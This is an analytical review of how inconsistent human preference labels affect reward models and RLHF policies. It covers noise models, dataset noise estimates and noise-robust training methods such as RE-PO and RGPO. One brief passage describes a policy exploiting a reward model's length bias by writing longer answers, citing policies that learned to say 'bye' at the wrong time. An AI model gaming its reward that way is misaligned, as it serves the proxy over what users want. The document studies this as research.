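Economists use *random utility* models, including the Bradley–Terry model, to describe choices that vary around a stable value. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, equivalent to a reward gap of 1.1, which a reward model can reasonably learn. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, but object that it doesn't distinguish constructed preferences from non-attitudes, or from choices that depend on something the reward model shouldn't learn,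 such as wording or order.

The harm done by non-attitudes depends on the question format. In a paired choice, someone with no preference who clicks at random picks each answer half the time. This pulls the reward gap between the answers towards zero, which is the right gap for that person. Random yes/no labels are more misleading. If 80% of annotators approve of a greeting 95% of the time and the other 20% click at random, its approval rate falls from 95% to 86%, even though nobody thinks the greeting is bad.

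The point about wording and order is stronger because their effects don't average out unless the developer varies the wording and order. The same is true of length. If annotators with no view of the content pick the longer answer 75% of the time, the reward model learns a reward gap of 1.1 in favour of the longer answer. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of that gap more precise but doesn't remove it.

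Inattention is a simpler explanation. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and judge clear cases consistently, and that it varies with wording and content. They give no figures to show that it persists among these people, and passing one check doesn't prove that someone read the next item. People may also read greetings and routine facts least carefully, which would explain why inconsistency varies with content.

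The researchers do blame inattention or confusion for two cases in which a chatbot just repeated the user's words. Annotators gave one reply 47 and 1, and the other 91 and 50. Those scores look similar in kind to the 89 and 15 for the geocaching answer. The researchers separate the cases only by their own reading of the content, and they acknowledge that they can't observe what annotators were thinking.

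Another reply is that a better noise model, with separate settings for each annotator and each item, could handle all this. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the four categories need different treatments and that inconsistency is biased towards permissive ratings. The evidence for that bias is weak, and a model with a separate threshold for each annotator can already represent permissive ones. But they are right that more flexible statistics aren't enough, because a model can't estimate how sensitive people are to wording unless some of them judge the same item in more than one wording. The four categories are therefore more useful for deciding what data to collect than for sorting labels developers already have.

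### Consistent people who disagree

Annotators who disagree may each be certain of their choice. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual labels from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted the pairs where annotators favoured different answers, leaving out those with only ties or slight preferences. The pairs they counted made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

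The researchers then read samples of these pairs and marked the likely causes, sometimes more than one per pair. Length was the most common cause, marked in 38% of pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. About a fifth of the pairs in each dataset had prompts with more than one reasonable interpretation. Errors in the answers were marked as a cause in 14% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators disagreed over a 356-word answer and a 53-word one.

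Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect personal taste rather than mistakes. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the answers rather than from repeated judgements. Someone who chose the short necklace answer may always prefer short answers, or may barely have cared which one they chose.

PRISM offers some evidence that scores vary more between people than within one person. In 40 cases where different people scored exactly the same exchange, Kirk and colleagues found an average difference of 35 points between the highest and lowest scores. When one person scored identical answers, the average difference was about 6 points. Three people who asked "Does God exist?" and got the reply "yes" scored it 71, 17 and 17. Part of the larger difference may come from how people use the slider, and it was easier for one person to be consistent because most of the identical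 answers appeared together.

In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues predicted people's harm ratings better when they tailored models to individuals. Tailoring wouldn't help if people differed only through random error, though some of the improvement may come from learning how strict each person is. People with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. But personal traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits.

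### Telling a split from wavering

Suppose 100 annotators compare answers A and B, and 60 choose A. Those 60 might always choose A and the other 40 always choose B, or all 100 might be alike, each choosing A 60% of the time. The labels look the same in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model fits the same reward gap of 0.41. Asking the same annotators again would distinguish the two cases, but collecting labels from more people would not.

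| Measurement | 60 always choose A, 40 always choose B | Everyone chooses A 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Share of choices for A | 60% | 60% |
| Two different people match | 52% | 52% |
| The same person matches their earlier choice | 100% | 52% |

More generally, let p be an annotator's own chance of choosing A. Then, for a given pair,

test–retest agreement − agreement between different people = 2 × the variance of p across annotators.

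The difference is 48 percentage points when people have fixed opposite views and zero when they all have the same chance of choosing A. Real groups probably fall in between. If people repeated 68% of their choices on this pair, the variance in their chances of choosing A would be 0.08. For example, half of them might choose A about 88% of the time and the other half about 32%. The calculation assumes that people don't remember their first choice and that the side on which an answer appears doesn't affect either choice.

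A single score per answer turns the fixed split into a mild preference for A that nobody holds. Adding a third answer can reverse the ranking. Suppose the group of 60 ranks the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the group of 40 ranks them B, C, A. A beats B and C 60% of the time each, while B always beats C. If the developer collects equal numbers of all three comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model scores B about 0.3 higher than A and predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, although 60% of people prefer A.

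When every pair gets the same number of comparisons, the model ranks answers by their total wins. It ranks B first because B wins 70% of its comparisons. B is a defensible choice because nobody ranks it last, but A would win a majority vote against B. By using this model, the developer has in effect chosen a voting rule, perhaps without realising it.

Combining labels before training can also hide disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined HelpSteer2 ratings. The average gap between its scores for the two answers was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner. The gap was still 1.22 points when they disagreed, and 1.34 when each answer had annotators who strongly preferred it.

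Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) use the term *hidden context* for information that affects people's choices but is missing from the training data, such as who is choosing and what they want the answer for. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, an analysis of 1,500 written responses from PRISM, found that people often distinguished between what a chatbot should do by default and what it should do on request. An annotator may prefer a blunt answer only when the user has asked for one, but a paired choice doesn't record that condition.

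People can also mean different things by the same word. In that analysis, 49% of people asked for truthfulness, but some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted the chatbot to share unpopular views. Repeating the question wouldn't reveal this, because an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive may both make the same choices again. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend interviewing some annotators about how they interpret the question. A clearer question may remove disagreement that comes from different interpretations. People who understand the question the same way and still disagree probably want different things from the chatbot.

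## What do inconsistent labels do to the reward model and the policy?

Random labeling errors shrink the reward gaps between answers and increase the number of labels a developer needs, but the reward model can still rank answers correctly as long as annotators pick the better one more than half the time. Errors that consistently favor one kind of answer, such as the longer one, can reverse the ranking, and collecting more labels doesn't correct them. The harm to the policy depends on which kind of error dominates. Published noise figures rarely show which kind does, and some don't measure errors.

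### Random errors shrink the reward gap

Suppose an annotator would choose A over B with probability p, and each label has the same chance ε (the flip rate) of coming out as its opposite. The label says A if the annotator chose A and it didn't flip, or chose B and it did:

recorded P(A) = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If p is 90% and the flip rate is 20%, the labels favour A 74% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model then fits a reward gap of log(0.74/0.26), or 1.05, instead of 2.20. A still scores higher than B at any flip rate below 50%.

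Flipped labels also increase the number of labels needed to detect a preference. By the formula, flips multiply A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2ε. Random error in a measured percentage falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the smaller lead takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. The last column of the table gives the number of labels at which the 95% margin of error equals the lead when 60% of people really prefer A.

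| Flip rate | Fitted gap when p is 90% | Labels needed for a close pair | Labels to detect a 60% preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.20 | 1× | 96 |
| 10% | 1.52 | 1.6× | 150 |
| 20% | 1.05 | 2.8× | 267 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 6.25× | 600 |
| 40% | 0.32 | 25× | 2,401 |

A reward model usually averages over similar pairs rather than repeated labels, but the same multiplier roughly applies to the size of the dataset.

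The smaller gap also weakens the policy's training. Under the usual drift penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of A over B by e^(gap/β), where β is the penalty's strength. With β at 1, a gap of 2.20 multiplies the odds by 9, but a gap of 1.05 multiplies them by only 2.8.

Lowering β can't compensate for every pair, because large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones. With a flip rate of 20%, very small gaps shrink by 40% and a gap of 5 shrinks by 73%. The fitted gap never exceeds 1.39, because at most 80% of labels can favour the better response, however much better it is. A β low enough to restore the large gaps would make the policy overreact to the small ones.

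### Errors that lean one way

Suppose A is short and correct, and B is long and wrong. Annotators give A 1 point for being correct, but they also give B 1.6 points for its length without realising it. They then choose A only 35% of the time, and the reward model learns to score B 0.6 points higher than A. Increasing the number of labels from 100 to 10,000 only narrows the margin of error around that 35%, from 9 percentage points to 1.

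An average error rate can hide pairs that annotators usually get wrong. If annotators choose the worse answer 10% of the time on four-fifths of pairs and 65% of the time on the rest, the average error rate is 21%. A uniform error rate of 21% would leave every pair in the right order, but here a fifth of the pairs are reversed.

The reward model may also apply the length bonus to answers that no annotator has seen. During training, the policy can increase its reward by writing longer answers to every prompt, much as Meta's policies learned to say "bye" at the wrong time.

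Shared beliefs can cause the same problem. If all annotators overestimate how well a car can drive, they'll all favour the fast route, and adding annotators won't help. Dandekar and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of the final policy that depends on how far annotators' beliefs are from an idealised set of beliefs. In their simulations, annotators who assumed that the system would act optimally often gave less useful labels.

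Methods designed for random label errors may not cope with errors that depend on the behaviours being compared. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) simulated errors that depended on features such as how similar two movements were. In some of these settings, a leading noise-resistant method learned control tasks significantly worse.

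### When no set of scores fits the choices

So far, each answer has had a true score that errors obscure. But people's choices may not fit any set of scores, as with circular choices or groups with opposite tastes. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what Bradley–Terry training learns in that case. They show that the average loss equals

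a constant + a weighted average of the mismatch between actual and predicted choice probabilities,

where each pair's weight is how often it appears in the data. The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. Training therefore finds the closest fit that a single score per answer allows, and gives priority to the pairs that appear most often.

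So the developer's choice of pairs can change the ranking. In the earlier example, 60 annotators ranked three answers A, B, C and 40 ranked them B, C, A. B scored highest when each pair was compared equally often. If the developer compares B with C less than a third as often as each of the other pairs, A scores highest, even though the annotators' preferences are the same.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory with simulated comparisons among 16 items. One set of choices followed the Bradley–Terry model. The other didn't, but its closest Bradley–Terry fit was the same. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores for both sets approached the same target. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first set and from 10.2 to 6.6 for the second. Much of the second set's remaining error comes from the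 Bradley–Terry model's assumption, and more data can't remove that part.

They also prove that the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly if, for each prompt, the winning and losing answers come from two independent sources, such as a strong model and a weak one. The fit is more doubtful when the winning answer is an edited version of the losing one, because the two are then closely related.

### Are 39% or 48% of labels wrong?

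Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimate the share of noisy labels in five public datasets.

| Dataset | Original judgement | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm in one answer | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness rating of one answer | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model's rating of one answer | 6.09% |
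| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's public preference data) | Paired choice | 38.97% |
| SHP (from votes on Reddit comments) | Comparison of two comments | 47.77% |

The researchers used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions. The percentages are the share of labels Cleanlab flagged, and no one checked whether those labels were wrong.

The low figures are all for datasets that rate single answers, while both high figures are for datasets of comparisons. This is probably because Pan and colleagues train reward models on single answers. They count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, about twice its roughly 160,000 pairs, so they seem to have split each pair into a winner labelled 1 and a loser labelled 0. The classifier then has to predict whether an answer won without seeing the other answer.

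That would produce apparent errors even in perfect data. Suppose annotators always choose the better answer, and the classifier has an exact measure of each answer's quality. An answer that is better than 70% of the alternatives wins 70% of its comparisons, so the classifier predicts a win and is wrong 30% of the time. Averaged over all answers, its predictions contradict a quarter of the labels, although every label is correct. Cleanlab has stricter cut-offs, so it would flag fewer. But real classifiers have much less information about the answers, and one that guessed at random would contradict half the labels, however accurate they were.

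The 47.77% figure for SHP is also hard to reconcile with another result. Pukdee and colleagues trained small reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of several datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback prompts, treating a stronger reward model's choices as correct. The model trained on SHP matched those choices 78.4% of the time, and the one trained on HH-RLHF 74.0%. If 47.77% of SHP's labels were random flips, 10,000 of them would be worth about as much as 20 clean labels on close pairs, which could hardly produce that accuracy. SHP's advantage over HH-RLHF doesn't prove that its labels are cleaner, though, because its topics may be closer to those in the test.

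HelpSteer's 3.58% isn't an error rate either. If annotators consistently overrate long answers, the classifier can learn to do the same, and Cleanlab won't flag those labels. The method is best at finding isolated, unusual labels and may miss the shared errors that do the most harm.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) define noise differently, as disagreement with a reference such as an expert's choice. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, they cite a range of 19% to 37% for crowd workers' choices on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot test questions. But experts make mistakes too. If the crowd worker and the expert are equally error-prone, that much disagreement could come from flip rates of only 11% to 25%.

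### How much does the policy lose?

Gao and colleagues are better known for finding that 10 percentage points more noise can lower the policy's win rate by 30 points. This figure applies only to very noisy data, but their abstract doesn't mention that, and neither does *Robust Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which repeats the figure.

The experiment used T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the researchers grouped them into four pairs. They labelled each pair using a larger reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth, then added errors to these labels and trained the policy with DPO. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which the same reward model scored the trained policy's answer higher than the starting model's. The tasks were summarising Reddit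 posts and answering prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data.

When less than 30% of labels were wrong, raising that share by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. The win rate fell by 20 to 30 points only when more than 40% of labels were wrong. Even with 45% wrong, the trained policy beat its starting model more than half the time. With random labels, it did slightly worse than the starting model.

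The flip-rate formula explains why the decline gets steeper. Raising the noise from 10% to 20% reduces the better answer's lead in the labels from 80% to 60% of its true size. The same increase from 40% reduces the lead from 20% to zero, so a policy trained on labels with 50% noise has nothing useful to learn.

The researchers tried three kinds of noise: random flips, choices that followed the Bradley–Terry model, and random errors in each answer's score. All three did similar harm at the same error rate, and the researchers concluded that the rate matters rather than the type. But none of the three favoured a feature such as length, so this conclusion doesn't cover errors that consistently favour one kind of answer. The same large reward model supplied the labels and judged the results, so the experiment is weak evidence of what human readers would notice.

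Pan and colleagues give more recent figures for the policy, from models with 7 billion parameters. They flipped 20% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, trained reward models with and without correction for noise, and used each one to train a policy. The language model DeepSeek-V3 judged whether the policies' responses to harmful requests were safe. The best correction raised the share of safe responses by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model and test, which suggests that moderate random noise does noticeable but limited harm. However, the researchers didn't report a policy trained on the original labels, so the full harm from the flips is unknown, and they trained each policy for only 20 steps.

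Cao and colleagues also argue that genuine disagreement is equivalent to noise for an algorithm that learns a single set of preferences. That describes the algorithm accurately, but removing a minority's labels moves the policy further from what that minority wants, whereas removing random errors brings it closer to what people want.

### Should developers keep only the clear cases?

If label noise does harm, an obvious remedy is to train only on pairs with a clear winner. Two papers from the AI conference AAAI seem to disagree about whether this works.

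Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated walking figure to stand, walk and run. Fifty people compared each pair of short clips, and the majority choice became the label. After the first round, the researchers trained separate policies on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, 100 random pairs and the 100 with the least agreement. A score of 1 in the table means the policy did as well as one trained on the task's true reward.

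| Training pairs | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random pairs | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Choosing the pairs with the least agreement gave the worst results. Choosing those with the most agreement did no better overall than choosing at random, and its advantage in running was within the normal variation between training runs.

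The same study shows that labels can differ from the "correct" ones, which are based on the true reward, without harming the policy. In the first round, the crowd's labels matched the correct ones for only 58% to 75% of pairs, depending on the task. Yet policies trained on the crowd's labels did better on all three tasks than those trained on the correct labels. Metcalf and colleagues think this is because people could call a tie, while the program that supplied the correct labels always picked a winner. Later in training, the policies trained on the correct labels did better, although people by then agreed with each other more. On the standing task, the crowd-trained policy averaged 0.61 after the last round of labels, compared with 0.96 for the policy trained on the correct labels.

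The second paper, *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025), favours selecting which pairs to train on. The researchers trained a reward model on about 120,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, kept the pairs with the largest reward gaps, and trained a new reward model on those. They then used the new model to train a policy, and GPT-4 compared the policy's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. The table gives the best win rate for each way of choosing pairs.

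| Starting model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest gaps | Share kept for largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried several subset sizes and reported the one that did best on the test prompts. But large-gap pairs beat random subsets at nearly every size, so selecting them probably did help.

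It's less clear why selection improved the policy. It barely changed how often the reward models picked the right answer in new pairs, but it made them more confident, with larger gaps between the two answers' rewards. Larger gaps push the policy further from its starting model under the same drift penalty, so a weaker penalty might have produced some of the same improvement. The researchers didn't test this.

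The two results are compatible because the studies started with different labels. HH-RLHF has one label per pair, so many close pairs probably have the wrong winner, and removing close pairs removes errors. Metcalf and colleagues had already removed most random errors by asking 50 people about each pair. If 60% of people favour the better clip, a majority of 50 will choose it about 90% of the time. Selecting pairs by agreement then removes few errors but still discards useful comparisons.

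The amount of data differed too. Lin and colleagues kept roughly 50,000 to 70,000 pairs after selection, while Metcalf and colleagues chose 100 from 173 usable pairs. Only about 30 of those 173 had at least moderate agreement, so most of the "high-agreement" set fell below that level. The highest- and lowest-agreement sets also shared at least 27 pairs, which weakens the comparison between them.

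Pukdee and colleagues offer a more general explanation, that a reward model learns best when the gaps between answers are large and the comparisons cover the differences that will matter later. Selecting clear cases increases the gaps but can reduce coverage. In their simulations, both extremely easy and extremely hard comparisons gave poor coverage and low accuracy. A walking figure may learn from obvious pairs that falling over is bad, but not which of two steady walks is better.

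Gao and colleagues' filtering tests fit this explanation. When errors were concentrated in close pairs, keeping only pairs with a predicted choice probability above 80% improved the policy, even though it removed more than half the data. When labels were flipped at random, filtering didn't help, because clear pairs were mislabeled as often as close ones. Very strict filtering hurt in every case. These tests used the true scores to decide which pairs were close, but a real developer has only an imperfect reward model.

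That limitation matters most when errors consistently favour one kind of answer. If a reward model has learned to favour long answers, some of its largest gaps will be between long and short ones. Selecting the pairs with the largest gaps then keeps the labels most affected by the bias and removes comparisons between answers of similar length, which could have taught the new model about quality.

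## How can labels be collected and used so that inconsistency does less harm?

Hidden checks can catch careless annotators, and several training methods reduce the influence of labels that look wrong. Both approaches work best against random errors and do little about a bias that most annotators share. Training methods that rate annotators by how often they match the consensus can also remove the influence of a small minority with firm views. With real human labels, these methods have usually raised win rates by a few percentage points.

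### Questions with known answers

A company that buys labels can't see how carefully an annotator works. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who judges a pair properly with probability θ and otherwise clicks at random. If θ is 0.8, the annotator gets 90% of clear-cut pairs right. To estimate θ, the company hides some pairs with known answers, called *golden questions*, among the others. It pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough.

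A handful of hidden questions with known answers isn't enough to separate careful annotators from inattentive ones. Suppose the company hides five and requires five correct answers. Someone who pays attention half the time and guesses otherwise gets each one right 75% of the time and passes the test 24% of the time. A careful annotator who is right 95% of the time passes only 77% of the time. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 18, the inattentive annotator passes 9% of the time and the careful one 92%.

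Annotators can also adjust their effort to the pass mark. If there are 200 clear-cut golden questions and the mark is 90%, someone who guesses on a tenth of them still gets about 95% right and almost always passes, so there is little reason to try harder. If the company raises the mark to the standard it wants, some people who meet that standard will fail by bad luck. Liu and colleagues prove that, because annotators adjust their effort, the variance in who gets the bonus shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions, instead of exponentially. Going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4.

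To check whether annotators are careful, the researchers recommend golden questions in which one answer is clearly better, because even a careful annotator might make the "wrong" choice between two similar answers. These questions should look like all the others, so that annotators can't recognize them and be careful only on those. The researchers found suitable pairs by picking the ones a reward model was most certain about. On most of the six public datasets, the model agreed with the human label for over 90% of the pairs in its most certain tenth.

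A test with 90 annotators from Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, compared golden questions with a traditional attention check, which tells people which option to select. The difference in accuracy on the remaining pairs between annotators who passed and those who failed was larger with golden questions. This suggests that golden questions are better at identifying careful annotators, but it doesn't show that a bonus makes annotators more careful.

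A careful annotator with a bias can easily pass a check based on golden questions. The annotators in the earlier example, who unknowingly gave long answers a bonus of 1.6 points, usually got the ordinary pair wrong. On a golden question where the shorter answer is 5 points better, they would still choose correctly 97% of the time. Choosing the questions with a reward model could make this worse, because a reward model that favours length will be most certain about pairs in which the longer answer wins. A developer can include clear cases in which the longer answer is wrong, but this only catches biases that somebody has thought of.

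### Hidden repeats and bonuses

Developers can show annotators some pairs twice to check their consistency, even without knowing the correct answers. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier paper that used the same model of attention to develop a self-consistency check. In that model, an annotator who pays attention a fraction θ of the time repeats their choice on a clear-cut pair with probability (1 + θ²)/2. This is 100% for an annotator who always pays attention and 62.5% for one who does so half the time. But on a pair with a reward gap of 1, even a fully attentive annotator repeats their choice only 61% of the time, so a fair check compares annotators on equally difficult pairs.

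Even with the sides swapped, repeats don't catch someone who always picks the longer answer, since that person is perfectly consistent.

Bonuses reward whatever the check measures, so if the golden questions were chosen using a biased reward model, annotators who share its bias will earn more. Paying people for agreeing with each other is riskier, because someone with unusual tastes would earn more by guessing other people's answers than by giving their own. The labels would then look more consistent but contain less information about what people want.

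### Three labels on one pair, or one label on each of three?

If annotators are right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote of three is right 90% of the time. The two extra labels could instead have covered two new pairs.

For training, it is usually better to label new pairs than to label the same pair repeatedly. Under the flip-rate formula, a label that is right 80% of the time is worth about 0.36 of a perfect label for detecting a slight preference. Three such labels on different pairs are worth about 1.08 perfect labels, while a majority vote of three on one pair is worth about 0.63. The advantage disappears if preparing a new pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label, as it might when the prompts come from scarce experts or the answers are expensive to generate.

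Developers can make repeated labeling cheaper by asking a third person only when the first two disagree. This produces the same majority as always asking three people, but uses an average of 2.32 labels per pair instead of 3.

Repeated labels are more useful for test data than for training data, because errors in single labels make a good reward model look less accurate than it is. Developers also need some repeats to find out how much annotators disagree and who is careless. But taking the majority label can make a shared bias worse. If three annotators each independently pick the worse answer 65% of the time, the majority picks it 72% of the time.

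In the RLBFF experiments with real reward models, requiring stricter agreement between annotators improved accuracy up to a point, even though it removed most of the data. This suggests that agreement can be worth some loss of data. The experiments don't settle how to spend a labelling budget, because the researchers were filtering labels they already had.

### Softening every label

*Label smoothing*, the simplest way to allow for errors in training, treats every label as slightly uncertain. It uses the same loss as graded probabilities on a strength scale, but gives every pair the same target, 1 minus an assumed flip rate. If that rate is 10%, training stops widening the reward gap at 2.2, where the predicted chance of choosing the winner is 90%.

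The results of label smoothing are mixed. In *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) added it to DPO and three similar methods, using two language models. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares each answer with a reference answer. The length-adjusted win rate rose in four of the eight combinations of method and model and fell in four.

They also tested rDPO, which adjusts the loss so that the effects of randomly flipped labels cancel out on average. The developer must know the flip rate in advance, and rDPO did worse than ordinary DPO with both models.

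### RE-PO, step by step

RE-PO tries to work out which labels are wrong while it trains the policy. It does this in a loop:

1. Assume that every annotator is right 90% of the time. This is their reliability, η.
2. For each label, take the probability p that the current policy assigns to the annotator's choice, and calculate the probability that the label is correct: w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).
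3. Train on the label with weight w and on its opposite with weight 1 − w.
4. Move each annotator's reliability a tenth of the way towards the average w of their labels in that batch.
5. Repeat with the next batch.

Suppose the policy gives an annotator's choice a probability of only 20%. The chance that the label is correct, w, is 69% if the annotator's reliability is 90%, and 27% if it is 60%. If an annotator with a reliability of 90% has an average w of 70% in a batch, their estimated reliability falls to 88%.

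With DPO, RE-PO reverses the direction of training only if the annotator's reliability is below 50%. Otherwise, it mostly ignores surprising labels. In the example with a w of 27%, training moves the policy's probability from 20% towards 27%, which is still towards the annotator's choice. Cao and colleagues describe a stronger effect, writing that training moves towards the opposite choice when w is close to zero.

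The table shows how hard each method pushes towards the recorded winner, assuming a flip rate of 10%.

| Method | Policy favours the winner by 1 point | Policy favours the loser by 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| Label smoothing | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| rDPO | 0.39 | 1.11 |
| RE-PO | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Ignoring surprising labels helps if the policy is right and the label is wrong. In one example, the task was to classify a text about a film with a single number. The response labeled as better gave the right number followed by a long list of unrequested problems, while the other gave the number and a short explanation. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% chance that this label was correct.

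But RE-PO can also ignore a correct label that the policy hasn't learned yet. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones if the policy's probabilities are already correct. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could cause RE-PO to treat wrong labels as reliable.

RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate in all eight cases, by 1.3 to 7.0 points, though label smoothing did better in two of them. The 7-point gain, for Mistral-7B trained with DPO, is probably inflated because it used the settings that scored best on this same benchmark. Other settings gave gains of 1.6 to 4.9 points. The data for these tests didn't identify annotators either, so RE-PO treated all the labels as coming from one person.

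The most relevant test used MultiPref, which has labels from 227 identified human annotators, with no errors added artificially. RE-PO raised the win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% with Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% with Llama 3. The gains were similar with a different language model as judge.

### Estimating reliability from votes alone

RE-PO rates annotators partly by how well their labels match the policy's preferences. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes RGPO, which avoids this by comparing annotators only with each other, before training begins. RGPO estimates how often each annotator would choose A, B or a tie for each possible true label. These rates can identify annotators who choose ties too often as well as those who are often wrong. RGPO alternates between estimating the rates and estimating the true labels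 until both stop changing.

RGPO then drops the pairs whose most likely label is a tie and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. The weighting is mild, since with the setting used for the Llama 3 result below, a 3–2 split among equally reliable annotators still counts 58% as much as a unanimous vote. Dropping ties changes the data more, because RGPO classifies 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% when every annotator counts equally.

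On MultiPref, RGPO raised Llama 3's length-adjusted win rate from 35.6% with ordinary DPO to 38.3%. RGPO reached 37.5% without the weighting step, so most of the gain came from re-estimating the labels. With Qwen2.5, a stronger model, the gain was about 1 point, and the score on the harder Arena-Hard benchmark fell by about 1 point.

The researchers also report gains on HelpSteer2. With SimPO, a relative of DPO, Llama 3's length-adjusted win rate gained almost 12 points and ended 10 points above the untrained model's. Without the length adjustment, the same policy won less often than the untrained model (25.6% against 31.6%), and it scored lower on Arena-Hard. Every Qwen policy trained on HelpSteer2, with or without RGPO, had a lower length-adjusted win rate than the untrained model.

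HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated each position in the list of labels as if it were one person. They found systematic differences between positions, but couldn't tell from them which people were reliable. Even on MultiPref, most of the lowest reliability scores belonged to people who had labelled very few pairs.

### Errors that depend on the answers

Some pairs are harder to judge than others, whoever the annotator is. FA-DPO, the method in *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), uses the same formula as RE-PO for the probability of a label, but with a flip rate for each pair instead of each annotator. It estimates that rate from the answers' length, how predictable their text is, and the gap between the policy's scores for them.

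FA-DPO's gains over ordinary DPO are large when researchers add the label errors themselves. With 40% of labels flipped in UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 ranked 78.9% of clean test pairs correctly after FA-DPO and 65.0% after ordinary DPO. Its win rates against the starting model were 68.5% and 56.1%, respectively.

This test favoured FA-DPO, though, because the simulated flips followed the same type of formula that FA-DPO uses to detect them and depended mostly on length, which was available to FA-DPO. Without added flips, a small model's win rate on UltraFeedback was 66.9% with FA-DPO and 67.0% with DPO. On a second dataset, it was 88.7% with FA-DPO and 87.0% with DPO.

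FA-DPO is also poorly suited to correcting the most familiar shared bias, annotators' preference for longer answers. To estimate how reliable a label is, it uses the average length of the two answers and how much their lengths differ, but not which answer the annotator chose. It can learn that labels are less reliable when one answer is much longer, but not that the errors favour the longer answer.

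### Leaving some labels unmatched

SelectiveRM, a method by Pan and colleagues, uses *optimal transport*, a mathematical way to match two sets of items with the smallest total mismatch. It matches yes/no labels with the reward model's predictions. The mismatch is small if the two texts are similar and the label agrees with the prediction. SelectiveRM matches only a fixed share of the labels and leaves out those with the largest mismatch, such as a "no" on an answer when very similar answers all got a "yes".

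To test SelectiveRM, a noise-correction method, researchers converted ratings into yes/no labels, flipped 20% of them and trained small reward models. On HelpSteer, the average squared error was 0.083 with ordinary training and 0.063 with SelectiveRM. That was only slightly better than the best of the other noise-correction methods, which reached 0.066.

SelectiveRM also requires an estimate of the share of labels to leave out. The researchers set this share using Cleanlab, the program that flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF. If most of the flagged labels are correct, using the same method on HH-RLHF would discard a lot of good data.

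The main results differ in what they measure, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable across rows.

| Study | Data | Errors | Measure | Ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | MultiPref, Llama 3 | Real | Win rate | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| Huang and colleagues | MultiPref, Llama 3 | Real | Win rate | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 | 40% added | Correct rankings | 65.0% | 78.9% |
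| Pan and colleagues | HelpSteer | 20% added | Squared error | 0.083 | 0.063 |

### What happens to a consistent minority

All four methods treat some kind of disagreement as a sign of error. RE-PO treats annotators as less reliable when they disagree with the policy, and RGPO does so when they disagree with other annotators. FA-DPO and SelectiveRM treat labels as less reliable when they don't fit the pattern in the rest of the data. Any of these methods can therefore treat a careful annotator's unusual tastes as errors.

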